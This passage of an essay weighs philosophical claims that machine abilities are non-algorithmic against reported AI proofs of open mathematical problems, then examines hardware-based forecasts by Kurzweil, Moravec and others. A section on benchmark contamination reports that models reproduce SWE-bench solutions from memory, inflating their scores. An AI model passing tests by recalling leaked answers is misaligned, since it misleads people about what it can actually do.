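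The refutation does make it harder to argue that learning must take an astronomical amount of time. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a standard reason for expecting NP-hard problems to take exponential time. Without it, NP-hardness implies only that the time required eventually outgrows every polynomial, if the usual assumption is true. That might still be feasible for situations of the size people actually face. However, the new algorithm does not make learning fast, since translating a learning problem into 3-SAT could produce a vastly larger problem.

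Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, questions whether critics who think the mind is physical should assume that P and NP differ. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable unless P equals NP, he argues, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. He finds it easier to doubt that P and NP differ than to believe in such a coincidence.

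A less drastic explanation is that evolution had to produce only one kind of organism in one world, rather than solve every problem of some general type. Producing that organism may never have been among the hard cases. Evolution also didn't learn by imitating examples of human behaviour.

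## What AI systems have done with abilities called non-algorithmic

Besides arguing from theorems, Bringsjord and Marks name particular things they say computers can't do, and AI systems have since done several of them. An AI model on a digital computer runs an algorithm, so an algorithm can do whatever the model does. How much we can learn from each success depends on what people contributed to it and whether the model had already seen the answer.

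### Bringsjord's challenges

In his 2022 interview with Mind Matters News, Bringsjord described three tasks that he thought a machine could not do. One was to instantly turn a single sentence into a coherent, "somewhat gripping" story of 500 words. The only exception he allowed was that a machine might do this by plagiarising something from the internet.

Another was a puzzle that Bringsjord gave machines "no chance" of answering and explaining, because they would have no existing data to draw on. Ryan has three apples and Jonathan has five. How many more apples do they need to reach the seventh prime number, and why? They have eight together and the seventh prime is 17, so they need nine more.

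His third challenge was to contribute to mathematics, which he said no AI system had ever done.

Ordinary chatbots now write the story and solve the puzzle in seconds. Readers can test the story-writing by giving a chatbot a sentence so odd that probably nobody has used it before, such as "The bishop's left ear stood for mayor and won." The chatbot will write a coherent 500-word story, and it can't have copied the whole plot, though readers may disagree about whether the story is gripping.

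A short program can find the seventh prime and subtract eight, so solving the puzzle was never a good candidate for a non-algorithmic ability. The hard part for a computer was turning the question from everyday English into that calculation, which language models now do without a programmer writing rules about apples.

Bringsjord also suggested that it might be possible to prove that no computer can work out what a sentence means in an arbitrary context. "The camera ate the mouse" sounds absurd on its own but makes sense as a reply to someone who asks whether the cameraman filmed a passing mouse. He may be right about the general problem. Suppose two friends agree that "bingo" will mean "yes" if a certain program eventually stops and "no" if it runs for ever. Anyone who could always work out the meaning of "bingo" under agreements like this could solve the halting problem. But people can't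 solve it either, so such a proof wouldn't show that people understand sentences better than machines can.

### Theorems from a single prompt

Mathematics gives the clearest results, because mathematicians can check a proof no matter who or what produced it. In May 2026 a model built by OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine's column *Transformation*, said the model had used "some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but he did not think any human should get credit for the solution itself.

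OpenAI published ten more results in August and hundreds of papers in October. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, puts the October total at 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. For those results, people built the model and chose the question but did not guide the model towards the answer.

In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns maps that use polynomials to send each point of a space to another point. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches volumes near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician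 Akhil Mathew suggested the problem to Alpöge, and several independent mathematicians verified the disproof.

A person can also help a model without knowing the mathematics. Jared Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to make a serious attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. MindStudio, an AI software company, reports that he then sent mostly encouragement, not technical advice. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it improved on the best human result on a related question. Anthropic says Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then studied how the work related to earlier research. Another employee, Eric Easley, worked with Claude to produce a version that a computer could check.

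### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It concerns the zeta function, which for any complex number *s* with a real part greater than 1 is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to other values of *s*. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some "trivial" cases, every *s* for which ζ(s) = 0 has a real part of exactly ½. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that the conjecture implies the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

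The expected number of primes up to *x* is the integral of 1/ln t from 0 to *x*. When *x* is a million, this is about 78,628, which is about 130 more than the true number, 78,498. The Riemann hypothesis implies that, for every *x* above 2,657, the error is less than √x ln x/(8π), which is about 550 when *x* is a million.

The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that the real parts of the zeros all stay below some fixed number less than 1. An OpenAI paper with no named human authors proved it, and human experts have since analyzed the proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

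On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. He published it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. They had made four checks:

- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.
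- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one stated in Mathlib.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of these checkers come with a formal proof of their own, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

Alpöge contributed far more than a prompt. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account. He had the idea of combining two techniques that worked in a simplified "toy" setting, and he guided Claude to a comparable setting for the real problem. He wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line", and gave an example that he expected to astonish other mathematicians. The proof links many theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another,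 and Claude suggested a chain of √X of them to deal with a sum over the numbers up to X.

Quanta Magazine judged that this proof, unlike other recent AI results, seemed to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore weaker evidence of what a machine can do alone than the single-prompt results, even though it is a much greater theorem. Someone who thinks mathematical insight is non-algorithmic could credit Alpöge with the insight and Claude with the labour. Alpöge's account makes this hard to believe, since he says that many of the surprising ideas came from Claude. But it is one person's account of a long collaboration, and nobody has repeated the experiment without him.

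The proof does weaken a different objection. AI companies try their models on many problems and announce the successes, so the earlier results might have come from famous problems that happened to be easy for machines. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's reply that the Riemann hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. It therefore could not have been chosen afterwards for having turned out to be easy.

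Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon, and forecasters could infer little from the lack of a known method about when one would appear. In July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a solution in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they expected one in about 2035. Mowshowitz notes that many of them don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026.

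### Leaked answers and unreliable scores

Landgrebe and Smith argue that people read too much into AI test scores. Language models learn from large amounts of internet text, which may include the test questions and answers, a problem known as contamination. A high score may then reflect memory rather than ability.

Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 software problems from real projects. A model has to change a project's code to fix a reported fault, and it succeeds if the changed code passes the project's own tests. Companies often announced new models with a score on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked, and the best models scored nearly 80 per cent.

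In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. According to Landgrebe and Smith, OpenAI's staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4 per cent). Some tests rejected working solutions. The staff also found that models from several companies could reproduce some official solutions from memory.

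Memorising answers makes a model's score too high, while tests that reject correct answers make it too low. The auditors chose problems that a model had failed, so the 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit is a good reason to distrust a score of 80 per cent, but it doesn't show what the right score would be.

A later benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, includes problems from private commercial code to reduce contamination. Leading models scored about 23 per cent on it at release, while comparable models scored over 70 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder, so contamination explains only part of the difference.

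In one experiment, researchers hid a wrong option in multiple-choice questions, and some commercial models could guess what it was. This is hard to explain unless the models had seen the questions before. On Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If a company tests 20 equally good versions, and luck alone gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will on average be about 19 points above the versions' true level.

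Landgrebe and Smith don't treat this as proof that general AI is impossible. They say that a flawed test can't establish whether an ability is present or absent. They also accept that models still solve some problems on tests designed to prevent contamination, though with more modest results.

Contamination can't explain the proof of an open problem, because a model can't memorise a proof that nobody has written. An obscure problem might already have been solved in a forgotten paper, but that is hardly plausible for the Riemann hypothesis. The training data contained earlier mathematics that the proof uses. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. A human mathematician would also have had to learn that number theory from other people.

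Proof checking avoids another problem that Landgrebe and Smith describe. When one AI model marks another's answers, it tends to favour long answers and those with impressive citations. A proof checker tests only whether the proof is valid. But mathematics is unusual in having such a strict test. A model that can prove theorems may still be unreliable at work whose results are hard to check, which is much closer to the situations Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

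### What a success shows about computability

A working program shows that its task is computable, but this is trivial for a single proof, since a program could just print the text. The results are evidence of a general algorithm for finding proofs of this kind, because the models did not contain the proofs beforehand and the same model can work on many different problems. They also show that the task can be tractable, since the models did it on real computers in a practical amount of time.

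When a person guides the model, that person's messages are part of the input. Alpöge's work therefore shows that an algorithm can help prove the Riemann hypothesis with guidance like his. The single-prompt results support a stronger conclusion, because their input contained little more than the problem.

Given these results, anyone who cites mathematics as an example of a non-algorithmic ability has to say which part of mathematics they mean. The results don't show that every human ability is computable, that people find proofs the way language models do, or that a model experiences anything while it works.

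### Insight and Penrose's argument

In a sense, there was always an algorithm for proving the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean proof shows that the hypothesis follows from axioms and rules that a computer can apply. A program could therefore generate every string of symbols in order of length, check whether each was a proof, and stop when it found one. But this search would take far too long to be useful. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 symbols, and the known proof has 17 million lines.

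Human mathematicians don't search in this way, because they have a sense of which ideas are worth trying. This sense is a large part of what people mean by mathematical insight, and the part that seemed hardest to reduce to rules. The new theorems show that a program can also narrow the search enough to find important proofs, which considerably weakens the claim that this kind of insight must be non-algorithmic.

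Machine successes don't affect Penrose's formal argument, because a computer still corresponds to some formal system, however many theorems it proves. The flaws in his argument concern what people can know about their own reasoning, so these successes don't bear on them either. Bringsjord told Mind Matters News that he thinks Penrose is "fundamentally right" about the mind but that his reasoning fails.

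The new proof settles the example that Koellner used against Lucas. People learned with a machine's help that Peano arithmetic stays consistent when the Riemann hypothesis is added as an axiom.

Bringsjord has a better argument to fall back on. In the interview, he mentioned Gödel's expectation that mathematicians would one day need new axioms to deal with extremely large infinite sets. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis used existing axioms, so it is little evidence of whether a machine could find new ones. A program can easily propose new axioms, but it is hard to recognise which are true. Nobody has an independent way to check whether people can do this reliably, so it isn't clear that they have this ability. Even if they do, few mathematicians ever propose a new axiom.

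### Creativity, understanding and emotion

Marks has not changed his mind since these systems appeared. In a January 2026 letter offering to lecture for the engineering society IEEE, Marks (2026) called language models "incredible" and said they would change the way people do everything. He still maintained that AI would never have emotions, creativity or understanding. He compared these limits to the impossibility of trisecting an angle with only a compass and straightedge.

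Marks's claim about creativity lacks a proof comparable to Pierre Wantzel's 1837 proof that no sequence of compass-and-straightedge steps can trisect every angle. Wantzel's proof depends on exactly which tools are allowed, and the task becomes possible if the straightedge has two points marked on it.

Bringsjord tried to make creativity testable by devising the Lovelace test with Paul Bello and David Ferrucci. It is named after Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not originate anything. As Bringsjord describes the test, a machine must produce something remarkable that does not simply derive from earlier work. Its designers must also examine every detail of the machine and swear that they have no idea how it did this. He predicted that no machine would ever pass with a full-length novel, or with work at the frontier of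 mathematics or logic.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has a strong claim to meet the requirement for a remarkable product. It grew out of earlier work, including an argument by the mathematician Sergei Stepanov, but so does nearly all human mathematics. Its ideas were also unfamiliar: one expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline "reads like it was written by an insane person", and that only the Lean code was a reason to take it seriously. But Alpöge guided the work, so the result can't be credited to Claude alone.

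Whether any AI model could meet the requirement about its designers depends on how much the designers are allowed to know. Anthropic's engineers know how they trained Claude, but this doesn't tell them how it arrived at a chain of √X theta lifts. Bringsjord had already rejected this kind of ignorance, saying that engineers do know what is inside a trained system because they chose the data and set up the learning process. If that knowledge is enough to fail a machine, no trained model can pass, whatever it produces.

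Bringsjord also says that a machine fails his test as soon as there is an algorithm for producing its result. He applies this to AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game go, because mathematicians have proved that a perfect strategy for go exists. But nobody knows what that strategy is, and AlphaGo won without it. More importantly, this rule makes creativity non-algorithmic by definition, so he can't use the failure of machines to pass his test as evidence that human creativity is non-algorithmic without first showing that people pass it.

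Bringsjord agrees with Searle that computers understand nothing, and he supported this partly by saying that they were "clueless" when asked a few simple questions. That evidence is much weaker now that models can answer harder questions. Searle's thought experiment does not depend on computers giving wrong answers, so as their answers improve, the case against machine understanding has to rest more on that thought experiment alone.

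A chatbot can write a convincing letter of condolence, but this doesn't show that it feels grief. Most forecasts don't depend on whether machines have feelings, but Bringsjord thinks that feelings affect what a machine can do. He says that nobody can write a great novel or opera without understanding what it feels like to be someone else, which in his view requires consciousness. His view implies that an unconscious machine will never write a great novel, a prediction that people can test. A 500-word story about a bishop's ear is very little evidence against it. Bringsjord said that if a publisher found a literary blockbuster by a machine among its unsolicited manuscripts, it would "change everything economically". He would also have to decide whether the machine was conscious or whether writing a great novel doesn't require consciousness.

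## How forecasters turn processing power into a date

Kurzweil and several earlier forecasters chose their dates long before chatbots could write stories and solve puzzles. They had no human-level program to measure, so they measured the brain and the computer industry instead. The usual calculation has four steps:

1. Estimate how many operations a second a computer would need to match the human brain.
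2. Plot how many operations a second a fixed sum, usually $1,000, would buy in each past year.
3. Extend the curve into the future.
4. Read off the year in which it reaches the brain estimate.

### Counting the brain's operations

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, chose it because biologists understand it fairly well and robot vision programs do a similar job. About a million fibres run from the retina to the rest of the brain, and each one signals edges or movements in a small patch of the image. Moravec reckoned that the retina processes about ten images a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, so a computer doing the retina's work would need

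100 × 1,000,000 × 10 = 10⁹ instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. This estimate assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much work per cubic centimetre as the retina, and that people can write programs for thinking and talking that are as efficient as the ones for detecting edges.

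Moravec checked his figure against chess. An ordinary computer would have needed about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate, to examine positions as fast as Deep Blue. Since Deep Blue and Kasparov were about equally good, the estimate would be right if Kasparov applied his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth. Moravec found this plausible, but he had no separate measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. If his brain estimate had been a hundred times higher, an efficiency of 1 in 3,000 would have fitted just as well.

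Moravec's estimate had already risen twice. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalls that in the 1970s he counted switching operations in the brain and got 10¹² a second. In the mid-1980s he scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10¹³. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate another tenfold, to 10¹⁴.

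Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counted connections between neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second in each connection:

10¹¹ × 10³ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

Kurzweil used 10¹⁶ in his 2005 book. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006), he explains that he had tried four approaches, based on working models of particular brain regions, which gave figures between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶. The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), also gives 10¹⁹ for a simulation detailed enough to reproduce the important behaviour of every neuron and connection.

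The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith compared four methods of estimation in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than thirty experts and found a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations a second plausible, which includes both Moravec's figure and Kurzweil's. He thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough, and put the chance that matching the brain takes more than 10²¹ at under 10 per cent. He gave less weight to estimates like Moravec's, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain.

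Carlsmith assumes that powerful enough computers can in principle do any cognitive task the brain can do, and asks how powerful they would have to be. His figures are therefore not evidence for the computability premise. He also warns that the figures apply only if someone has the right software, "which may be very hard to create".

### The law of accelerating returns

The best-known trend in computing is Moore's law. As Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel stated it in the mid-1970s, the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Kurzweil regards this as part of a much longer trend. He plotted how much computing $1,000 would buy, using 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, and found that it doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001.

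Kurzweil explains this by what he calls the law of accelerating returns. People use each generation of technology to develop the next, so technology improves exponentially, and the rate of growth itself increases. Any single technology follows an S-shaped curve: it improves slowly, then rapidly, then levels off as it approaches its limits. Engineers then switch to another technology. Kurzweil counts four such switches in computing, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. He expected three-dimensional chips to come next.

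His appendix expresses the law in equations. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum will buy, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that people gain knowledge at a rate proportional to power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so knowledge and power both grow exponentially. If total spending on computers also grows exponentially, as N = c₃e^(c₄t), and people gain knowledge in proportion to N × V, then

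dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W.

The growth rate now rises exponentially too, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth.

The mathematics is correct, but the result depends on assumptions about how people gain knowledge. W also stands for knowledge of how to build computers, which is different from knowing how to make a computer think. Kurzweil says that similar formulas apply to knowledge of human intelligence, but all the data he fits to his equations concern the speed and price of computers.

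### From the curve to a year

If the doubling time stays the same, the last step of the calculation is a short formula:

years needed = T × log₂(B/P),

where T is the doubling time, B is the brain estimate and P is the power that the fixed sum buys now. The logarithm counts how many doublings separate P from B.

On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 bought about 10⁹ calculations a second in 1998. A brain's worth of computing, 10¹⁶ calculations a second, is 10⁷ times as much, which takes log₂(10⁷) ≈ 23 doublings. With a doubling every year, $1,000 would buy that much in 2021. Kurzweil's own date was 2023, because the doubling time on his curve is a little over a year until about 2015 and then gets shorter. From 2000 on, his curve also assumes special hardware that does brain-like calculations at a hundredth of the usual cost.

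The date depends on the logarithm of the brain estimate, so even a large error in the estimate changes the date little. If the true figure is a hundred times higher, reaching it takes log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 extra doublings. According to the transcript *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested to Kurzweil that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil replied that even an error of a factor of a billion would delay his date by only twenty-six years.

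Moravec's forecasts show the same effect. In the mid-1980s he expected a $10,000 computer to perform 10¹³ operations a second by about 2020 or 2030. In the 1990s he raised his estimate of the brain's processing power tenfold and cut the price of the computer to $1,000. These changes made the target a hundred times harder to reach, but his new date was about 2030 because computing costs had started to fall faster.

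Forecasters therefore have some reason to call their dates robust, at least against errors in the brain estimate. Errors in the doubling time, T, matter much more, because T multiplies everything else. The table starts from 10⁹ operations a second in 1998 and gives the year in which the same sum of money would buy enough processing power to match each brain estimate.

| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Doubling every year | Doubling every 18 months | Doubling every 2 years |
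|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 17 | 2015 | 2023 | 2031 |
| 10¹⁶ | 23 | 2021 | 2033 | 2045 |
| 10¹⁸ | 30 | 2028 | 2043 | 2058 |

(The 2045 in the table is a coincidence. Kurzweil's date for the singularity comes from a different calculation.)

Changing the doubling time from one year to two delays the middle estimate by more than twenty years. Grace (2015) quotes Moravec as writing in 2009 that the fall in costs had slowed since 1990 and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years. Grace knew of no evidence for this slowdown and thought recent prices were in line with his earlier forecast.

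A more basic problem is that the formula gives a year for any value of B, even if B operations a second would not be enough. If no algorithm could reproduce some human ability, no value of B would be correct for it, but a forecaster who entered 10¹⁶ would still get a date. The date would be the same if an algorithm existed but nobody knew how to find it.

The known algorithm for an ability might also be so slow that decades of exponential growth in hardware would bring only modest progress. In the truth-table method, for example, each extra statement in a formula doubles the number of rows to check. The 23 doublings that take a computer from 10⁹ to 10¹⁶ operations a second would let it handle only 23 more statements in the same time.

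### The calculation behind 2045

Kurzweil dates the singularity itself by comparing the world's computers with all human brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his reasoning from the 2005 book:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations a second, and the world will spend at least $10¹² a year on computing.
2. People will therefore add at least 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations a second of new capacity each year.
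3. Ten billion human brains, at 10¹⁶ each, also have a capacity of 10²⁶.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations a second, so the capacity people add each year will be about a billion times that of all human brains.
5. This will transform human life so profoundly that it will count as a singularity.

AI Impacts, a project that studies AI forecasts, points out that Kurzweil has no clear reason for choosing a billion. If machines matched the whole human race in the early 2030s, that might already be fairly disruptive. A threshold of a thousand or a million would give an earlier date.

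The fourth step also requires very fast growth. Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes 30 doublings, and to fit them between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, computing power per dollar would have to double every five or six months. If it doubled every year, the same growth would take until the 2060s. The 2045 date therefore depends on the claim that the growth rate will keep rising, and the calculation does not include software.

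### The speed explosion

A double exponential curve is very steep, but it never becomes infinite. Two other forecasters described a process that, mathematically, becomes infinite within a few years. The first was Ray Solomonoff, a founder of AI research. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he argued that once machines could do computer scientists' work, they would speed up their own improvement until the equations gave an infinite value.

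Solomonoff was much less certain about the steps leading up to this. He expected the hardware for a machine with roughly human problem-solving ability to cost about $100,000 by 2005, but he gave a range from 1986 to 2035 for the general theory of problem solving that the machine would need.

In Yudkowsky's 1996 version, each doubling of computing speed takes half as long as the one before, so an infinite number of them fits into four years. In the passage that Papworth copies, Yudkowsky starts with the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. He rewords this as every two years *of work*, and then as every two *subjective* years of work, meaning two years as the researchers experience them. The historical record supports the first statement, but we can't tell from it whether the other two are true, because all the researchers so far have been people, who think at much the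 same speed in every decade.

Physical limits would also stop the series before the four years were up. After ten doublings, the next one would have to take about 17 hours, and after twenty, a minute. In that minute, the machines would have to design a faster chip, manufacture it and start running on it. A factory takes weeks or months to turn a blank silicon wafer into finished chips, and faster designers would not speed up the chemistry. Signals inside a computer also cannot travel faster than light. Chalmers accepted that physics rules out infinite speed, but he thought a speed explosion might still push machines close to the physical limits.

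Kurzweil considered this kind of growth and rejected it. In his appendix, he notes that if knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its own square, dW/dt = W², it becomes infinite at a definite time. He found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), he writes that the singularity will bring vast but not infinite amounts of computation and intelligence.

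Yudkowsky, who had disowned his 1996 essay, later explained why faster computers might do little to speed up their own development. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he considers what would happen to Moore's law if Intel's engineers had computers from ten years in the future or the past. He concludes that little would change. Chips might double in power every seventeen or nineteen months instead of every eighteen, because computer speed is not the main limit on the engineers' work. This is a milder case than the one in the 1996 essay, because the engineers still think at human speed. But it is a good reason not to assume that each gain in processing speed brings an equal gain in research speed.

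Yudkowsky has also criticised the method itself of predicting AI's arrival from hardware. In his view, the date depends on three things: how much computing power people have, how much they know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power an AI needs at a given level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate the first from a graph, but not knowing either of the other two is enough to spoil the prediction.

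### Kurzweil's answer to Searle

Kurzweil wrote that adequate computing power is "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of intelligence. He made the point in a letter to The New York Review of Books, complaining that Searle's review of his 1999 book had ignored his main thesis. He argued that people would learn how to organise that power by reverse engineering the brain, which means examining it in microscopic detail, working out how each part does its job, and building machines that work in the same way.

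Kurzweil's plan was for scientists to first scan frozen brains one very thin slice at a time. He expected that by 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells would be able to travel through the capillaries of a living brain and scan it from inside. In *One Half of an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil (2001) describes an early success by Lloyd Watts, who had modelled more than a dozen brain regions involved in hearing. Speech recognition software that used his models could pick out one speaker against background noise.

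Kurzweil's dates depend heavily on the plan because he believed ordinary programming was improving much more slowly than hardware. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. Over 24 years, these rates would make programmers 16 times as productive and processors nearly 17 million times as powerful for the same price. If programmers had to write human-level AI by hand, it could arrive long after the hardware.

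Searle answered that Kurzweil's book had "virtually nothing about the actual working of the brain" and focused on "the computational advantages of superior hardware". In his review, he had quoted Kurzweil's admission that brute force was not enough without "the complete set of unifying formulas that underlie intelligence". Kurzweil had added that people would probably find the rest within a few more decades.

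Searle's complaint about the brain is relevant to the dates, though much of his reply is about consciousness, which has no bearing on when machines will match what people do. Kurzweil had a century of data on the price of computing, but his forecast for the formulas was little more than a hope. He tried to fill this gap with a chapter on software in his 2005 book.

Bringsjord has complained of a "hardware fetish" among believers in the singularity. The criticism fits the 2045 calculation and Yudkowsky's 1996 essay very well, but it is less fair to Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029, because he at least had a theory of where the software would come from.

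If a certain amount of computing power is necessary but not sufficient for human-level AI, the curve gives only the earliest possible date, and the real date could be much later. Estimates of the brain's computing power may not give even an earliest date. Carlsmith points out that the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way, so a program might need far less computing power than the brain seems to use.

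### Moravec on AI's slow start

Moravec had a different reason for thinking that hardware determines how fast AI advances. Most of the field's founders had believed that their computers were already powerful enough. Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, said that AI lacked theoretical breakthroughs, and joked that these would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

Moravec replied that AI had had little chance of succeeding on the computers available to researchers. Computers in general became about 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI researchers had less and less money to spend on each machine, and their programs still ran at about a million instructions a second. Once this speed began to double every year in the 1990s, programs started to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. He inferred that the ideas had existed for some time but the hardware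 had been too slow for them.

If he was right, a forecaster doesn't need a separate timetable for software, because researchers with faster machines soon find programs that use them. But his examples came from vision, speech and chess, and he was extrapolating from machines that, by his own comparison, had about the mental power of a housefly.

### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves criticised Kurzweil's view of software in *MIT Technology Review*. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that people could get this software only by understanding the brain in scientific detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045.

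Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they usually find it more complicated than they had thought, and they need more specialised knowledge and more elaborate theories to get any further. Progress in understanding the brain would therefore tend to slow down, while Kurzweil's forecast depended on it speeding up.

Allen and Greaves did not think better scanners would solve the problem. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they compared simulating a brain to simulating a bird in flight. A complete diagram of the bird's anatomy isn't enough, because it doesn't show how the parts work together. Similarly, a complete map of the brain's connections might not give scientists a working model.

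In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the 2005 book, since his article cited only the 2001 essay. His main answer to the complexity brake, which he had used before, was that the genome is too small to specify each of the brain's about 100 trillion connections separately. He put the useful information in the genome at 23 million bytes in 2001, less than the size of Microsoft Word, and at 30 to 100 million bytes in 2006. He argued that the genome must contain a fairly short set of rules, which build the brain through a great deal of repetition and randomness, and that experience then shapes the result. Scientists would therefore need to discover those rules rather than explain every circuit separately.

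This is a good answer to anyone who thinks every circuit in the brain has its own design. But a short set of rules can be very hard to discover or understand. Mathematicians still struggle to work out what some of the machines in the busy beaver problem do, though each machine has only a handful of rules. The genome also needs a living cell and a developing body to produce a brain, and these supply much that is not in the DNA. Nor does the genome contain anything a person learns after birth.

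AI Impacts concludes that the central disagreement is about how fast scientists are coming to understand the brain. Kurzweil's evidence was that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of databases were doubling about every year. Allen and Greaves could accept these measurements of data and still deny that understanding was growing at the same rate. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress, so his argument doesn't show that the software would be ready in time.

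Both sides paid most attention to brain science, but it was not the main source of the software. The AI models that have since proved new theorems came from training neural networks on large amounts of data, which is closer to creating something from scratch than to copying a brain.

### Training instead of copying

In his 2024 book *The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI. He now credited neural networks with much of the recent progress, and thought they had achieved little in earlier decades because computers were too weak to train them properly. The New Republic's *The Prophet* reports that in the 1960s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invited Kurzweil, then a teenager, to work on an early neural network called the Perceptron, and that Kurzweil never doubted computers would catch up with the idea.

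Training links hardware to software much more directly than reverse engineering does. A developer who trains a network uses computing power and data to produce what Carlsmith calls "software you wouldn't otherwise know how to make". More processing power can therefore help create the program as well as run it, which considerably strengthens the case for using hardware in a forecast.

The traditional formula uses the wrong number, because the brain estimate is the power a computer would need to run a finished human-level program, and training usually takes far more computation than running. In Carlsmith's example, a network does about 10¹⁰ operations to classify one photograph, but its developers used about 10¹⁹ to train it, a billion times as many. A forecaster would have to know how much training, on what data, produces which abilities, and nobody can learn that by counting neurons.

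Kurzweil's date for the singularity still comes from hardware alone. His date for human-level AI has a broader basis, but it depends on hardware more than his account of software suggests. In 1999 he was already predicting 2029, and he expected the software to come mainly from reverse engineering the brain. By 2024 he was giving trained networks a much larger role, but he kept the same date. If his software forecast had determined the year, that change would probably have moved it. By 2024, though, he could also defend the date with a different kind of evidence from the curve of computing power per dollar, because he could point to what those networks could do.

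## What more processing power has delivered

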